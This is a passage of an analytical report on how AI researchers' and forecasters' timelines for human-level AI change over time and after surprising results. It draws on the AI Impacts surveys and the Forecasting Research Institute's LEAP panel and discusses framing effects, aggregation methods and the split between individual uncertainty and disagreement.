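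Several mechanisms predict the same sign for one coefficient, so the table also lists something else to check in the individual answers.

| Mechanism | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared signal of known precision, equal confidence | $\beta_h$ and $\gamma_h$ near zero; ranges narrow equally after every result | $b_h$ and $c_h$ near zero; dates converge equally after every result | Everyone moves toward the same date |
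| Sticky information | $\beta_h$ near zero | $b_h$ positive at first, near zero after a year | Many people initially leave their forecasts unchanged |
| Noisy information | $\beta_h$ near zero | $b_h$ near zero at every horizon | Nearly everyone revises, and the average keeps moving in the same direction |
| Large shocks attract attention | $\beta_h$ positive for people who revise often | No fixed sign | More people revise after larger surprises, and those who rarely revise move toward the old consensus |
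| Unknown variance or tail risk | $\beta_h$ positive, after good and bad results alike | No fixed sign | The effect is strongest for people with few past errors to learn from |
| Fast or slow progress, with a shared reading of the evidence | $\gamma_h$ positive for sceptics and negative for optimists | Depends on where people start | The gap in log-odds stays constant |
| Different readings of the same result | No fixed sign | $b_h$ positive and lasting | Some people's dates move earlier while others' move later |

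The row for sceptics and optimists shows why a single coefficient for the whole panel can mislead. If the panel has similar numbers of both, $\gamma_h$ may be zero even though nearly everyone's uncertainty changed. Analysts should therefore split the panel by the dates people gave before the event.

Sticky information and different readings of the same result are easy to confuse in the first months, since both raise disagreement. Waiting twelve months would in principle separate them, but by then other AI results will have affected the panel. The direction of individual revisions is a more useful way to tell them apart. If people are just slow to update, those who have revised should all have moved in the same direction, and the others should follow over the next few surveys.

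## Repeated surveys of AI researchers since 2016

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest record of AI researchers' timelines. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. But the survey is a repeated cross-section and its main published result is a pooled distribution, so it shows fairly clearly how the median date moved and much less clearly how uncertainty and disagreement changed.

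### Who takes part

In 2016 and 2022, Katja Grace and her colleagues invited authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added four more venues, some of which cover a wider range of AI topics. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found working email addresses for 18,459 authors, tested payment on a random group of about 1,000, and then offered everyone $50. The survey was open for two weeks in October 2023.

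| Wave | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The fourth wave went out in December 2024, but AI Impacts had not released the results by the end of October 2025. AI Impacts has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose title continues "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

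Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had a response rate of 15%, so the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. A reader commenting on the survey argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI risk may never have opened it. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that such surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

Grace replied to the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The organisers had randomly assigned many questions to only part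 of the sample, which some critics mistook for most respondents skipping questions.

Most of the reply defends the survey's figures on human extinction, which had drawn the most criticism. The evidence on timelines is thinner, but it suggests any bias is modest. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and Grace and colleagues found that those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. A fully representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. Women were about 66% as likely to respond, but made up only around a tenth of the people contacted. Grace accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change.

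Comparing two waves mostly cancels any bias that stays the same, so the main concern is bias that changes between them. The organisers have varied the payment and the invitations over the years, and they tripled the number of venues in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that the new venues had no notable effect on opinion. Given the gap for people educated in Asia, a rise of 20 percentage points in their share of the sample would have moved the average date by only about two years.

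### How the wording changes the date

The organisers ask each timeline question in two ways and randomly assign each respondent to one of them. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each framing produces three points on a respondent's probability distribution, and a consistent forecaster would give the same distribution either way.

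Researchers' answers differ greatly between the two question framings. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. The pattern also holds for narrower questions. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents put the 50% chance at 2043 or earlier.

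Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. Part of the difference may come from which answers each form makes easy to give. Someone who thinks full automation is very far off can enter 0% for the next ten years, as the median respondent in the fixed-years group did for FAOL. On the other form, respondents give the years in which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, with no natural way to answer "never". Some people apparently entered enormous numbers instead. The mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

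Asking about occupations instead of tasks has an even larger effect. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts for FAOL were more than 60 years later than those for HLMI. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap but point to several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents consider four specific jobs and name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated, which may make them think of obstacles. Some may also think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may answer when automation will be adopted instead of when it will be feasible.

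The framing affects the dates people give much more than the width of their ranges relative to the wait. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. In the fixed-years group, the median answers were a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40. Both waits are twice as long in the fixed-years group, but in each group the wait for a 10% chance is a quarter of the wait for a 50% chance. This comparison covers only the earlier half of the distribution, but it suggests that proportional uncertainty is a more robust measure than the date.

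### The shift between 2022 and 2023

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, moving from 2061 to 2060, even though GPT-3 and major advances in protein structure prediction came in those six years. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between the second and third surveys, which AI Impacts counts as fourteen months apart. Over the same fourteen months, the forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

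Both shifts shortened the expected wait by about 35%, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for FAOL. The 48-year shift for FAOL looks more dramatic mainly because FAOL was so much further away to begin with. Part of that shift also reversed an earlier change, since the expected date had moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022.

Differences in framing can't account for the shift in HLMI forecasts between 2022 and 2023. The organisers used the same two framings in both surveys, and even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years under the fixed-years framing, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Grace and colleagues tested the change in FAOL forecasts among respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing and found a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.005).

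Forecasts for specific tasks moved by far fewer years than the forecast for HLMI, but the proportional changes were closer. For the 32 tasks in both waves, the date by which a task had an even chance of being achieved moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks were less than ten years away, so their dates had little room to move. Fourteen months also passed between the waves, so the average wait shortened by about 2.2 years. For a task that had been eight years away, that is a cut of more than a quarter, compared with 35% for HLMI.

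ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably contributed a lot to the change, but the same fourteen months also brought rival systems from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, two widely publicised open letters on AI safety, and the first moves toward regulation in several countries. Respondents may have reacted to the systems' abilities, to the investment that followed, or to hearing colleagues and journalists describe AGI as near. Two surveys, one before these events and one after, can't separate these causes.

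### Uncertainty and disagreement in 2023

To see how much researchers differed, it helps to start with the raw answers, before anyone has fitted a curve to them. Adamczewski gives these figures for the fixed-probabilities framing in 2023, in years from the survey:

| Question | 15th percentile of answers | Median answer | 85th percentile of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance of HLMI | 2 | 5 | 20 |
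| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance of HLMI | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Years until a 10% chance of FAOL | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Years until a 90% chance of FAOL | 35 | 100 | 500 |

Reading across a row gives disagreement. For an even chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers run from 7 years to 50. Reading down the middle column gives a rough idea of individual uncertainty, because the median answers for HLMI run from 5 years for a 10% chance to 50 years for a 90% chance. (The same person need not be at the median in all three rows, so 45 years is only an approximation to the typical width.)

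The two ranges cover different shares of their distributions, 70% and 80%, and both are skewed toward late dates. If both distributions are roughly log-normal, their standard deviations can be written as multiplying factors. For HLMI, the factor is about 2.5 within a typical person's answer and 2.6 between people, so uncertainty and disagreement contribute almost equally to the total variance on a log scale. For FAOL, the factors are 1.4 and 3.0, and disagreement makes up about 90% of the total. Relative to the length of the wait, the typical researcher is therefore much more certain about the date of FAOL than that of HLMI, but researchers disagree more with each other about FAOL.

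Respondents may not have realised how far apart they were. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44% said "not much", while only 10% said "a lot". The 44% isn't necessarily too high, because many people can be near the middle of a very wide range. Still, three in ten respondents to the fixed-probabilities question gave dates at most 7 or at least 50 years away, and most people with such dates must have thought their disagreement was moderate or small. If researchers don't know what their colleagues expect, a surprise could also change their forecasts by prompting them to talk and find out.

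### What aggregation and curve fitting do to the spread

Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to each person's three answers, then averaged the resulting curves into one. Adamczewski repeated the analysis with other methods at each step and found that the choice of averaging method affected the result far more than the choice of fitting method.

Suppose three researchers are certain that HLMI will arrive in 2030, 2050 and 2100 respectively. The mean of their probabilities is 33% by 2030, 67% by 2050 and 100% by 2100, so their disagreement appears as a wide pooled distribution. The median of their probabilities is 0% until 2050 and 100% afterwards, so the pooled forecast shows no uncertainty even though the researchers disagree.

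The survey data show the same effect in a milder form.

| Question | Aggregation | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The mean forecast takes almost 800 years to rise from a 20% to an 80% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), ten times as long as for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median forecast takes 55 years for both questions combined. The mean for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a minority of researchers give low probabilities for centuries, so that date doesn't reflect when a typical researcher expects full automation to become likely.

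Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. The median has a clear drawback for measuring how a surprise changes disagreement, because it can stay the same while the most extreme forecasts change a lot. He makes up for this by shading the middle half of individual curves around the median. That band is wider than it would be for a single question because it combines two definitions and two framings. He points out that, since answers depend so much on how the question is asked, one could say that expert opinion is unstable rather than that experts disagree.

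If the wording alone led half of the respondents to predict a wait twice as long as the other half did, combining the two groups would raise the variance between people by about 13% on a log scale, according to a rough calculation based on the spread in the fixed-probabilities group. Combining answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with answers about full automation of labor (FAOL) adds more variance, because the median wait for FAOL is three and a half times as long.

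Curve fitting has little effect on the pooled result, but it can badly distort individual uncertainty. The original analysis used gamma distributions, which have two adjustable parameters and so can't in general pass through three points. Poor fits usually matched two points and missed the third. In the worst fits, the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave FAOL or a similar milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. By Adamczewski's informal estimate, more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Because the errors affect the two answers that define the width of a person's range, the raw answers are better than the fitted curves for studying individual uncertainty.

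### Why forecasts of full automation look polarised

Adamczewski plotted the probabilities of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 from individuals' curves and found one large cluster near zero and another near one. He describes opinion as extremely polarised. He found no such split for HLMI in any year.

Researchers' probabilities for a given year can cluster near zero and near one even if the researchers themselves don't fall into two groups. Each person's probability rises from near zero to near one around their own central date. If that rise is short compared with the gaps between people's dates, most people will give a probability near zero or near one for any given year, depending on whether it falls well before or well after their own date.

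The figures for FAOL fit this explanation. Suppose researchers' central dates have a single peak at 70 years, with the log-normal spread estimated above, and each researcher's own range has the typical width. Then 34% of researchers would give FAOL less than a 10% chance within 70 years, and another 34% would give it more than 90%. The same calculation for HLMI, at its median of 20 years, puts only 11% at each end and spreads the rest fairly evenly between. The results differ only because researchers' disagreement about FAOL is much larger than their individual uncertainty.

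The question's framing accounts for part of the cluster near zero. Among people who happened to receive the fixed-years version, the median respondent gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance within 50 years, and at least 15% gave it no chance at all.

In a future survey, the histogram could look more or less polarised even if researchers' central dates stayed just as far apart. It would look more polarised if researchers became more certain of their own dates, and its two clusters could merge if a surprise made everyone less certain.

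### Comparing the spread in different waves

Adamczewski's percentiles cover only 2023, so the published comparison must use the pooled curves for the earlier waves. The table shows the gap between the 10% and 50% points for HLMI in each wave.

| Wave | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Years between them | Wait for 50% divided by wait for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 36 | 5.0 |
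| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 | 5.4 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 20 | 6.0 |

The gap between the 10% and 50% points shrank by more than a third in years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It grew slightly as a share of the wait until the 50% point, but the 10% points are so close to the survey dates that rounding could account for the increase. The pooled curve looks much as it would if every researcher had cut their expected wait by about the same proportion, which would have left both proportional uncertainty and proportional disagreement unchanged.

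The curve could also look the same if each researcher's range had narrowed while their dates moved apart, or the reverse. The 10% and 50% points leave out the later half of the distribution, where the sceptics are. Grace and colleagues plotted random samples of individual curves from 2022 and 2023. Respondents in both waves gave a wide range of predictions, but the plots are too rough to show a moderate change in spread.

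AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers for 2023. With the same data for every wave, an analyst could calculate each person's range and the spread of central dates separately, using only the framing and venues shared by all waves. That would give a much better estimate of whether disagreement changed, but it wouldn't show which individuals changed their minds.

### The researchers who answered twice

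In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and recontacted people who had answered in 2016 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, published in 2022). Among those who answered both times, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2062 to 2076.

The passage of time can't explain much of that shift, because three years without HLMI would move a forecast like the one from 2016 only about a year later. Taken at face value, the shift means these researchers had become noticeably more doubtful. But few people answered twice, and the change was not statistically significant, so a handful of revised answers could have produced it.

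Researchers whom Zhang and colleagues contacted for the first time gave a median of 2060 for a slightly different definition of human-level machine intelligence. Cross-sectional surveys gave medians of 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, so the median barely moved across the three samples in six years. The re-contacted group illustrates that a median can stay steady even when individuals change their forecasts a lot or different people answer.

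The 14-year change is also about as large as the 13-year shift of 2023, and in the opposite direction. The later shift deserves more weight because it is based on far more respondents. But nobody has published a study that surveyed the same researchers before and after ChatGPT's release, so it isn't possible to tell whether most researchers moved their dates earlier by a moderate amount or a minority moved theirs by decades. The difference matters because disagreement would have narrowed if the sceptics moved most, but grown relative to the expected wait if the people with early dates did.

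### Measuring the surprise as well as the reaction

Linking a change in timelines to a surprise requires some measure of what people had expected. The researchers surveyed in 2022 made no forecast of ChatGPT's release, and it may not have surprised some of them. But the survey also asks about 39 specific tasks, and the forecasts for each task can be tested once an AI system can do it.

Mathematics is the clearest case. In 2023 the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. In the December 2024 survey that date moved back to about 2054, even though Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems that July. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, which would be nearly three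 decades earlier than the 2024 survey's forecast.

AI Impacts could survey researchers about HLMI again after this result and compare their answers with those from 2024, but the survey's design would limit the comparison. Each respondent forecasts only four of the 39 tasks, so each task has about 250 estimates, and only some of those people also give a date for HLMI. To find out whether the most surprised researchers became less certain or moved closer to their colleagues, AI Impacts would have to recontact the people who answered both questions in 2024.

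## A monthly panel that follows the same forecasters

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the same group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public roughly once a month. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can therefore show how individuals' answers change, which the AI Impacts surveys mostly can't. Many of its questions ask for a range as well as a best guess. But so far the institute has published only one comparison of the same people's answers over time, and it covers AI's impact, not its arrival date.

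### Who is on the panel

The panel's founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. They include 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

The organisers wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and people who had worked on leading AI models. They listed about 4,000 people, of whom 280, or 7%, completed a survey. Others joined after invited experts recommended them. The response rate is about half that of the AI Impacts surveys, but LEAP also involves more work for participants. Each monthly survey has five or six questions and took the median expert 44 minutes. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year.

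The people who joined differed somewhat from the target group. Of those who joined, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of the target group. Another difference was that 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%. The organisers reweighted the answers to correct for such differences, and the overall results barely changed. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third.

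### From three percentiles to a pooled distribution

For most numerical questions, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The organisers score each percentile once the outcome is known and award prizes for accuracy. If $q$ is the answer for percentile $\tau$ and $y$ is the outcome, the penalty is

$$L_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

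For the 25th percentile, raising the answer by one unit adds 0.75 to the penalty if the outcome is lower and subtracts 0.25 if it is higher. The expected increase and decrease cancel out when the chance of a lower outcome is 25%, so a forecaster expects the best score if she gives her true 25th percentile. If she narrows her range to look more confident than she is, she should expect a worse score.

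To combine the answers, the organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's three percentiles. They use a beta distribution for quantities with a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit. The pooled distribution is the weighted average of these curves. By the law of total variance, its variance is the sum of individual uncertainty and disagreement.

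This method makes strong assumptions about the tails. Panelists describe only the middle half of their distributions, so the fitted curve has to fill in the rest, which accounts for 93% of the variance in a normal distribution. As in the AI Impacts surveys, the fitted curves also can't always match all three answers.

Across all the questions that asked for a range, individual uncertainty supplied 49% of the total variation in experts' forecasts and disagreement supplied 51%. If experts' true standard deviations were 20% larger than the fitted ones, and their means were unchanged, the share from individual uncertainty would be 58%. The near-even split is therefore only approximate, but the raw percentiles support it in these two examples:

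| | Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | Share of sales of recently approved US drugs from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert forecast | 18% | 25% |
| Median 25th and 75th percentiles given by experts | 9% and 28% | 10% and 43% |
| Middle half of experts' median forecasts | 9% to 30% | 10% to 50% |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% | 8.4% to 53.8% |
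| Variance from individual uncertainty | 53% | 48% |
| Variance from disagreement | 47% | 52% |

The second row approximates a typical expert's own range, and the third shows how far experts' central forecasts differ. The two ranges are about equally wide for work hours, but for drugs the central forecasts are spread slightly more widely.

The split also changes with the year being forecast, though not always in the same direction. For work hours, individual uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030. The total standard deviation rose from 5.7 to 22 percentage points, so uncertainty and disagreement both grew, but disagreement grew faster. For drug sales, disagreement's share of the variance fell from 59% for 2030 to 52% for 2040.

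Members of the public gave narrower ranges relative to their disagreement, and individual uncertainty accounted for only 37% of the variation in their forecasts. For the share of ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide in 2030, the public's median 25th and 75th percentiles were 5% and 20%, compared with 8% and 35% for experts. The public may have been overconfident, but it is impossible to tell until the outcomes are known.

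Experts' disagreement doesn't come mainly from differences between professions. The paper compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff in pairs on every question with a clear link to AI progress. Only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. A surprise that brought economists' average forecast closer to computer scientists' would therefore remove very little of the disagreement.

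### The first repeated question

Wave 1, in the summer of 2025, asked panelists how much impact AI would have had on human society by the end of 2040. They divided 100% probability among six levels of the technological Richter scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to compare technologies. Level 5 is a "technology of the month", such as a leading brand of windshield wipers. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards or social media, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is for events comparable to the rise of humans.

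Wave 8 repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves. It then calculated each person's expected level, which is the average of the levels weighted by the probabilities that person gave them. The table also shows the public's averages and the gaps between the groups.

| | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
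|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Gap between experts and superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |
| Gap between experts and the public | 0.68 | 0.81 | +0.13 |
| Gap between superforecasters and the public | 0.32 | 0.64 | +0.32 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, while the gap between experts and the public grew by about a fifth. Superforecasters started almost midway between the other two groups and ended much closer to the experts. The public may have updated slowly because they pay less attention to AI news, or they may have seen the same news and thought it less important.

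Individual answers moved much more than the averages. Of the matched panelists, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. If the changes were normally distributed, those shares would imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels.

With that much variation, the gap could have halved by chance. Even if all 60 superforecasters had answered both times, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.11 for them and about 0.06 for the other 204 people. Each group's rise is more than three times its standard error, so both rises are probably real. The gap narrowed by 0.19, only about 1.5 times the standard error of that change, 0.13.

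The large moves in opposite directions could mean that panelists interpreted nine months of AI news differently, but some of the movement is probably noise. The organisers consider the question too subjective to resolve, so they offer prizes for well-written reasoning but not for accuracy. A panelist might answer the question differently a week later without changing their mind. Asking some panelists twice within a few weeks would show how much of the variation is noise.

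The averages also don't show whether members of the same group moved closer together. Experts' average could have risen by 0.20 because everyone moved up slightly, or because a few people moved up a lot while others moved down. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, which hints at convergence. Superforecasters' answers became only slightly more concentrated, as their most common choice changed from level 7, with 38%, to level 8, with 43%.

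Expected levels also don't show how uncertain each person is. Someone who is certain of level 8 has the same expected level as someone who gives equal chances to levels 7 and 9. Since panelists assign a probability to every level, the organisers could calculate each person's standard deviation in both waves and measure uncertainty and disagreement separately.

Expected impact is also only an indirect measure of timelines. A panelist might raise her forecast because she expects AGI sooner, or because she expects society to adopt existing kinds of AI more widely. Another might expect AGI five years earlier than before but leave his forecast unchanged because he thinks regulation will limit its effects until after 2040.

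### A question about what the panel will say

Another Wave 1 question seems closer to a timeline, but its wording makes the answers hard to interpret. It describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can write prize-winning novels, do years of research in days, weeks or months, and outperform any freelance software engineer. The question asks what percentage of LEAP panelists will choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what has happened.

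The first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the average expert's probability of rapid progress. Critics pointed out in November 2025 that the answers were forecasts of how many people would choose that scenario, not probabilities that it would happen.

An answer to this question can mix an expert's own uncertainty with the disagreement she expects among panelists. Suppose one expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, in which case 80% of panelists would choose "rapid", and an 80% chance of slower progress, in which case 10% would. Her expected share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%, though the most likely share is 10%. Another expert is certain that progress will be mixed and that 24% of the panel will call it rapid. Both could answer 24%, but the first is uncertain about how fast progress will be, while the second only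 expects panelists to disagree about it.

The scoring rule for single estimates penalises the squared error, so the first expert should answer 24% instead of 10%. But panelists may not have worked this out. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had answered as if the question asked for his own probability.

The organisers corrected the paper to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. They defended the format on the grounds that forecasts can be scored against a later vote, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. They also argued that the paper's main findings rest on many other questions. The split between uncertainty and disagreement does come from questions with percentiles.

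The critics also objected that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots can load a dishwasher. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 would still have to choose "slow", so that answer covers both stagnation and considerable improvement. The organisers replied that "best matching" allows for outcomes outside the three descriptions, and agreed to include that phrase when reporting the results.

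Short summaries of LEAP's results have also caused a dispute. Wave 5 asked when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that "bullish" is the wrong word for the superforecasters' views and that the summary omits nuance in the full report. Good Judgment maintains the list the panel's superforecasters come from, so it has an interest in how people describe them.

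### The first dates for AGI

LEAP first asked for an AGI date in Wave 8. The experts' median of 2050 comes from that wave and assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. AGI again counts as existing once more than half of the panelists agree that it does, but this time panelists gave a probability that a majority would agree, so their answers are easier to interpret. The forecast dates may still be later than when panelists expect the technology itself, since a majority might take time to recognise it.

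The Forecasting Research Institute describes AGI in two ways in the same post. The detailed criteria require the performance of a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 standards, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote instead describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. The detailed criteria are the better guide to what the dates mean, and any repeat of the question should use exactly the same wording.

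A first set of answers can't show whether experts' timelines have become longer or shorter. The median of 2050 is three years later than the 2047 median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but the two surveys asked different people about different abilities. The AI Impacts question includes physical tasks, and its median isn't conditional on the event happening before 2100.

That condition could also hide or even reverse a change when LEAP repeats the question. Suppose a panelist gives AGI a 60% chance before 2100, including 30% by 2045, so her conditional median is 2045. After a surprise, she raises her chance of AGI before 2100 to 90%, adding all 30 percentage points to the years after 2045. Only a third of her total probability now falls by 2045, so her conditional median moves later even though she has become more confident that AGI will arrive this century. Analysts should therefore combine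 the two answers into an unconditional chance of AGI by a fixed year.

### Results that came sooner than the panel expected

LEAP also asks about specific results, so it can measure how much a result surprised each panelist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers Wave 4, from November and December 2025. In that wave, the median expert forecast a best AI score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

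That seems to put progress about five years ahead of the median forecast, but the test was small. A reader commented that it had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to about two problems. The result surprised some panelists much less than others, since a quarter of the superforecasters had expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

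During Wave 8, an AI model came close to the performance the panel forecast for the end of the year. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

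Even before that result, the experts' medians were hard to reconcile with steady progress. An increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year implies doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would complete eight-hour tasks in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. Perhaps experts expected progress to slow, though medians can also conflict because they come from different people. The median superforecaster gave 2028, which fits the trend better.

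The survey stayed open for a few days after METR's announcement, but comparing early and late answers would be a weak test of the announcement's effect. People who answer late may differ from those who answer promptly. Asking the same panelists for an AGI date before and after such a result would be a better test.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts after the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. LEAP had asked in August and September 2025 whether AI would solve one of them or substantially assist in doing so. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the answers of 277 experts:

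| By the end of | Bottom quarter of experts at or below | Median | Top quarter of experts at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

The median probability for 2027 was 10%. For 2040, a tenth of the experts gave a chance of 10% or less and another tenth gave 95% or more.

The standardised surprise defined at the start also works for yes-or-no questions. If a forecaster gave an event probability $p$ and it happened, the outcome is 1, the mean of her forecast is $p$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Using the mean as the centre gives

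$$S=\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

If we take the 2030 forecasts at face value, the proof has a surprise of 3 for an expert who gave it a 10% chance, 2 for one who gave it 20%, and 1 for one who gave it 50%. The same event therefore surprised some experts three times as much as others, which makes it useful for testing how surprise affects their timelines.

But the forecasts reflect the question's resolution rules as well as what experts thought AI could do. The question resolves "yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports by the deadline that a solution has been found. A majority of five specialist mathematicians must then agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

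The Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize, so a proof published in November 2026 can't win one before late 2028. But the LEAP question doesn't require an award, and the institute could confirm the solution before giving one. If it doesn't confirm the solution until the award, the 2027 question will resolve "no" despite the proof. The only prize it had awarded when the panel answered came more than seven years after the solution was published. A similar delay would also produce a "no" for 2030.

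Many experts with low forecasts mentioned this delay. A forecaster might have given AI a 50% chance of solving a problem by 2030, but only a 40% chance that the Clay Institute would then confirm the solution in time. Her answer would be 20%, the same as someone who gave AI only a 20% chance and expected quick confirmation. The proof would surprise the second person much more than the first.

Other experts gave low forecasts because they doubted that current AI could do original mathematics at all. Some thought this would need entirely new architectures, or that systems combining known techniques couldn't make deep conceptual advances. These experts have the strongest reason to revise their AGI dates after the proof, unless they decide that success in mathematics, where a computer can check each step, means little for other kinds of work. Experts with high forecasts had often cited the 2025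 Olympiad gold medals and rising scores on FrontierMath, so the proof mostly confirms what they already believed.

If the Clay Institute confirms the solution and the mathematicians accept AI's contribution, everyone's probability will be 100%, so disagreement on the question will disappear. Experts could still disagree as much as before, or more, about when AGI will arrive.

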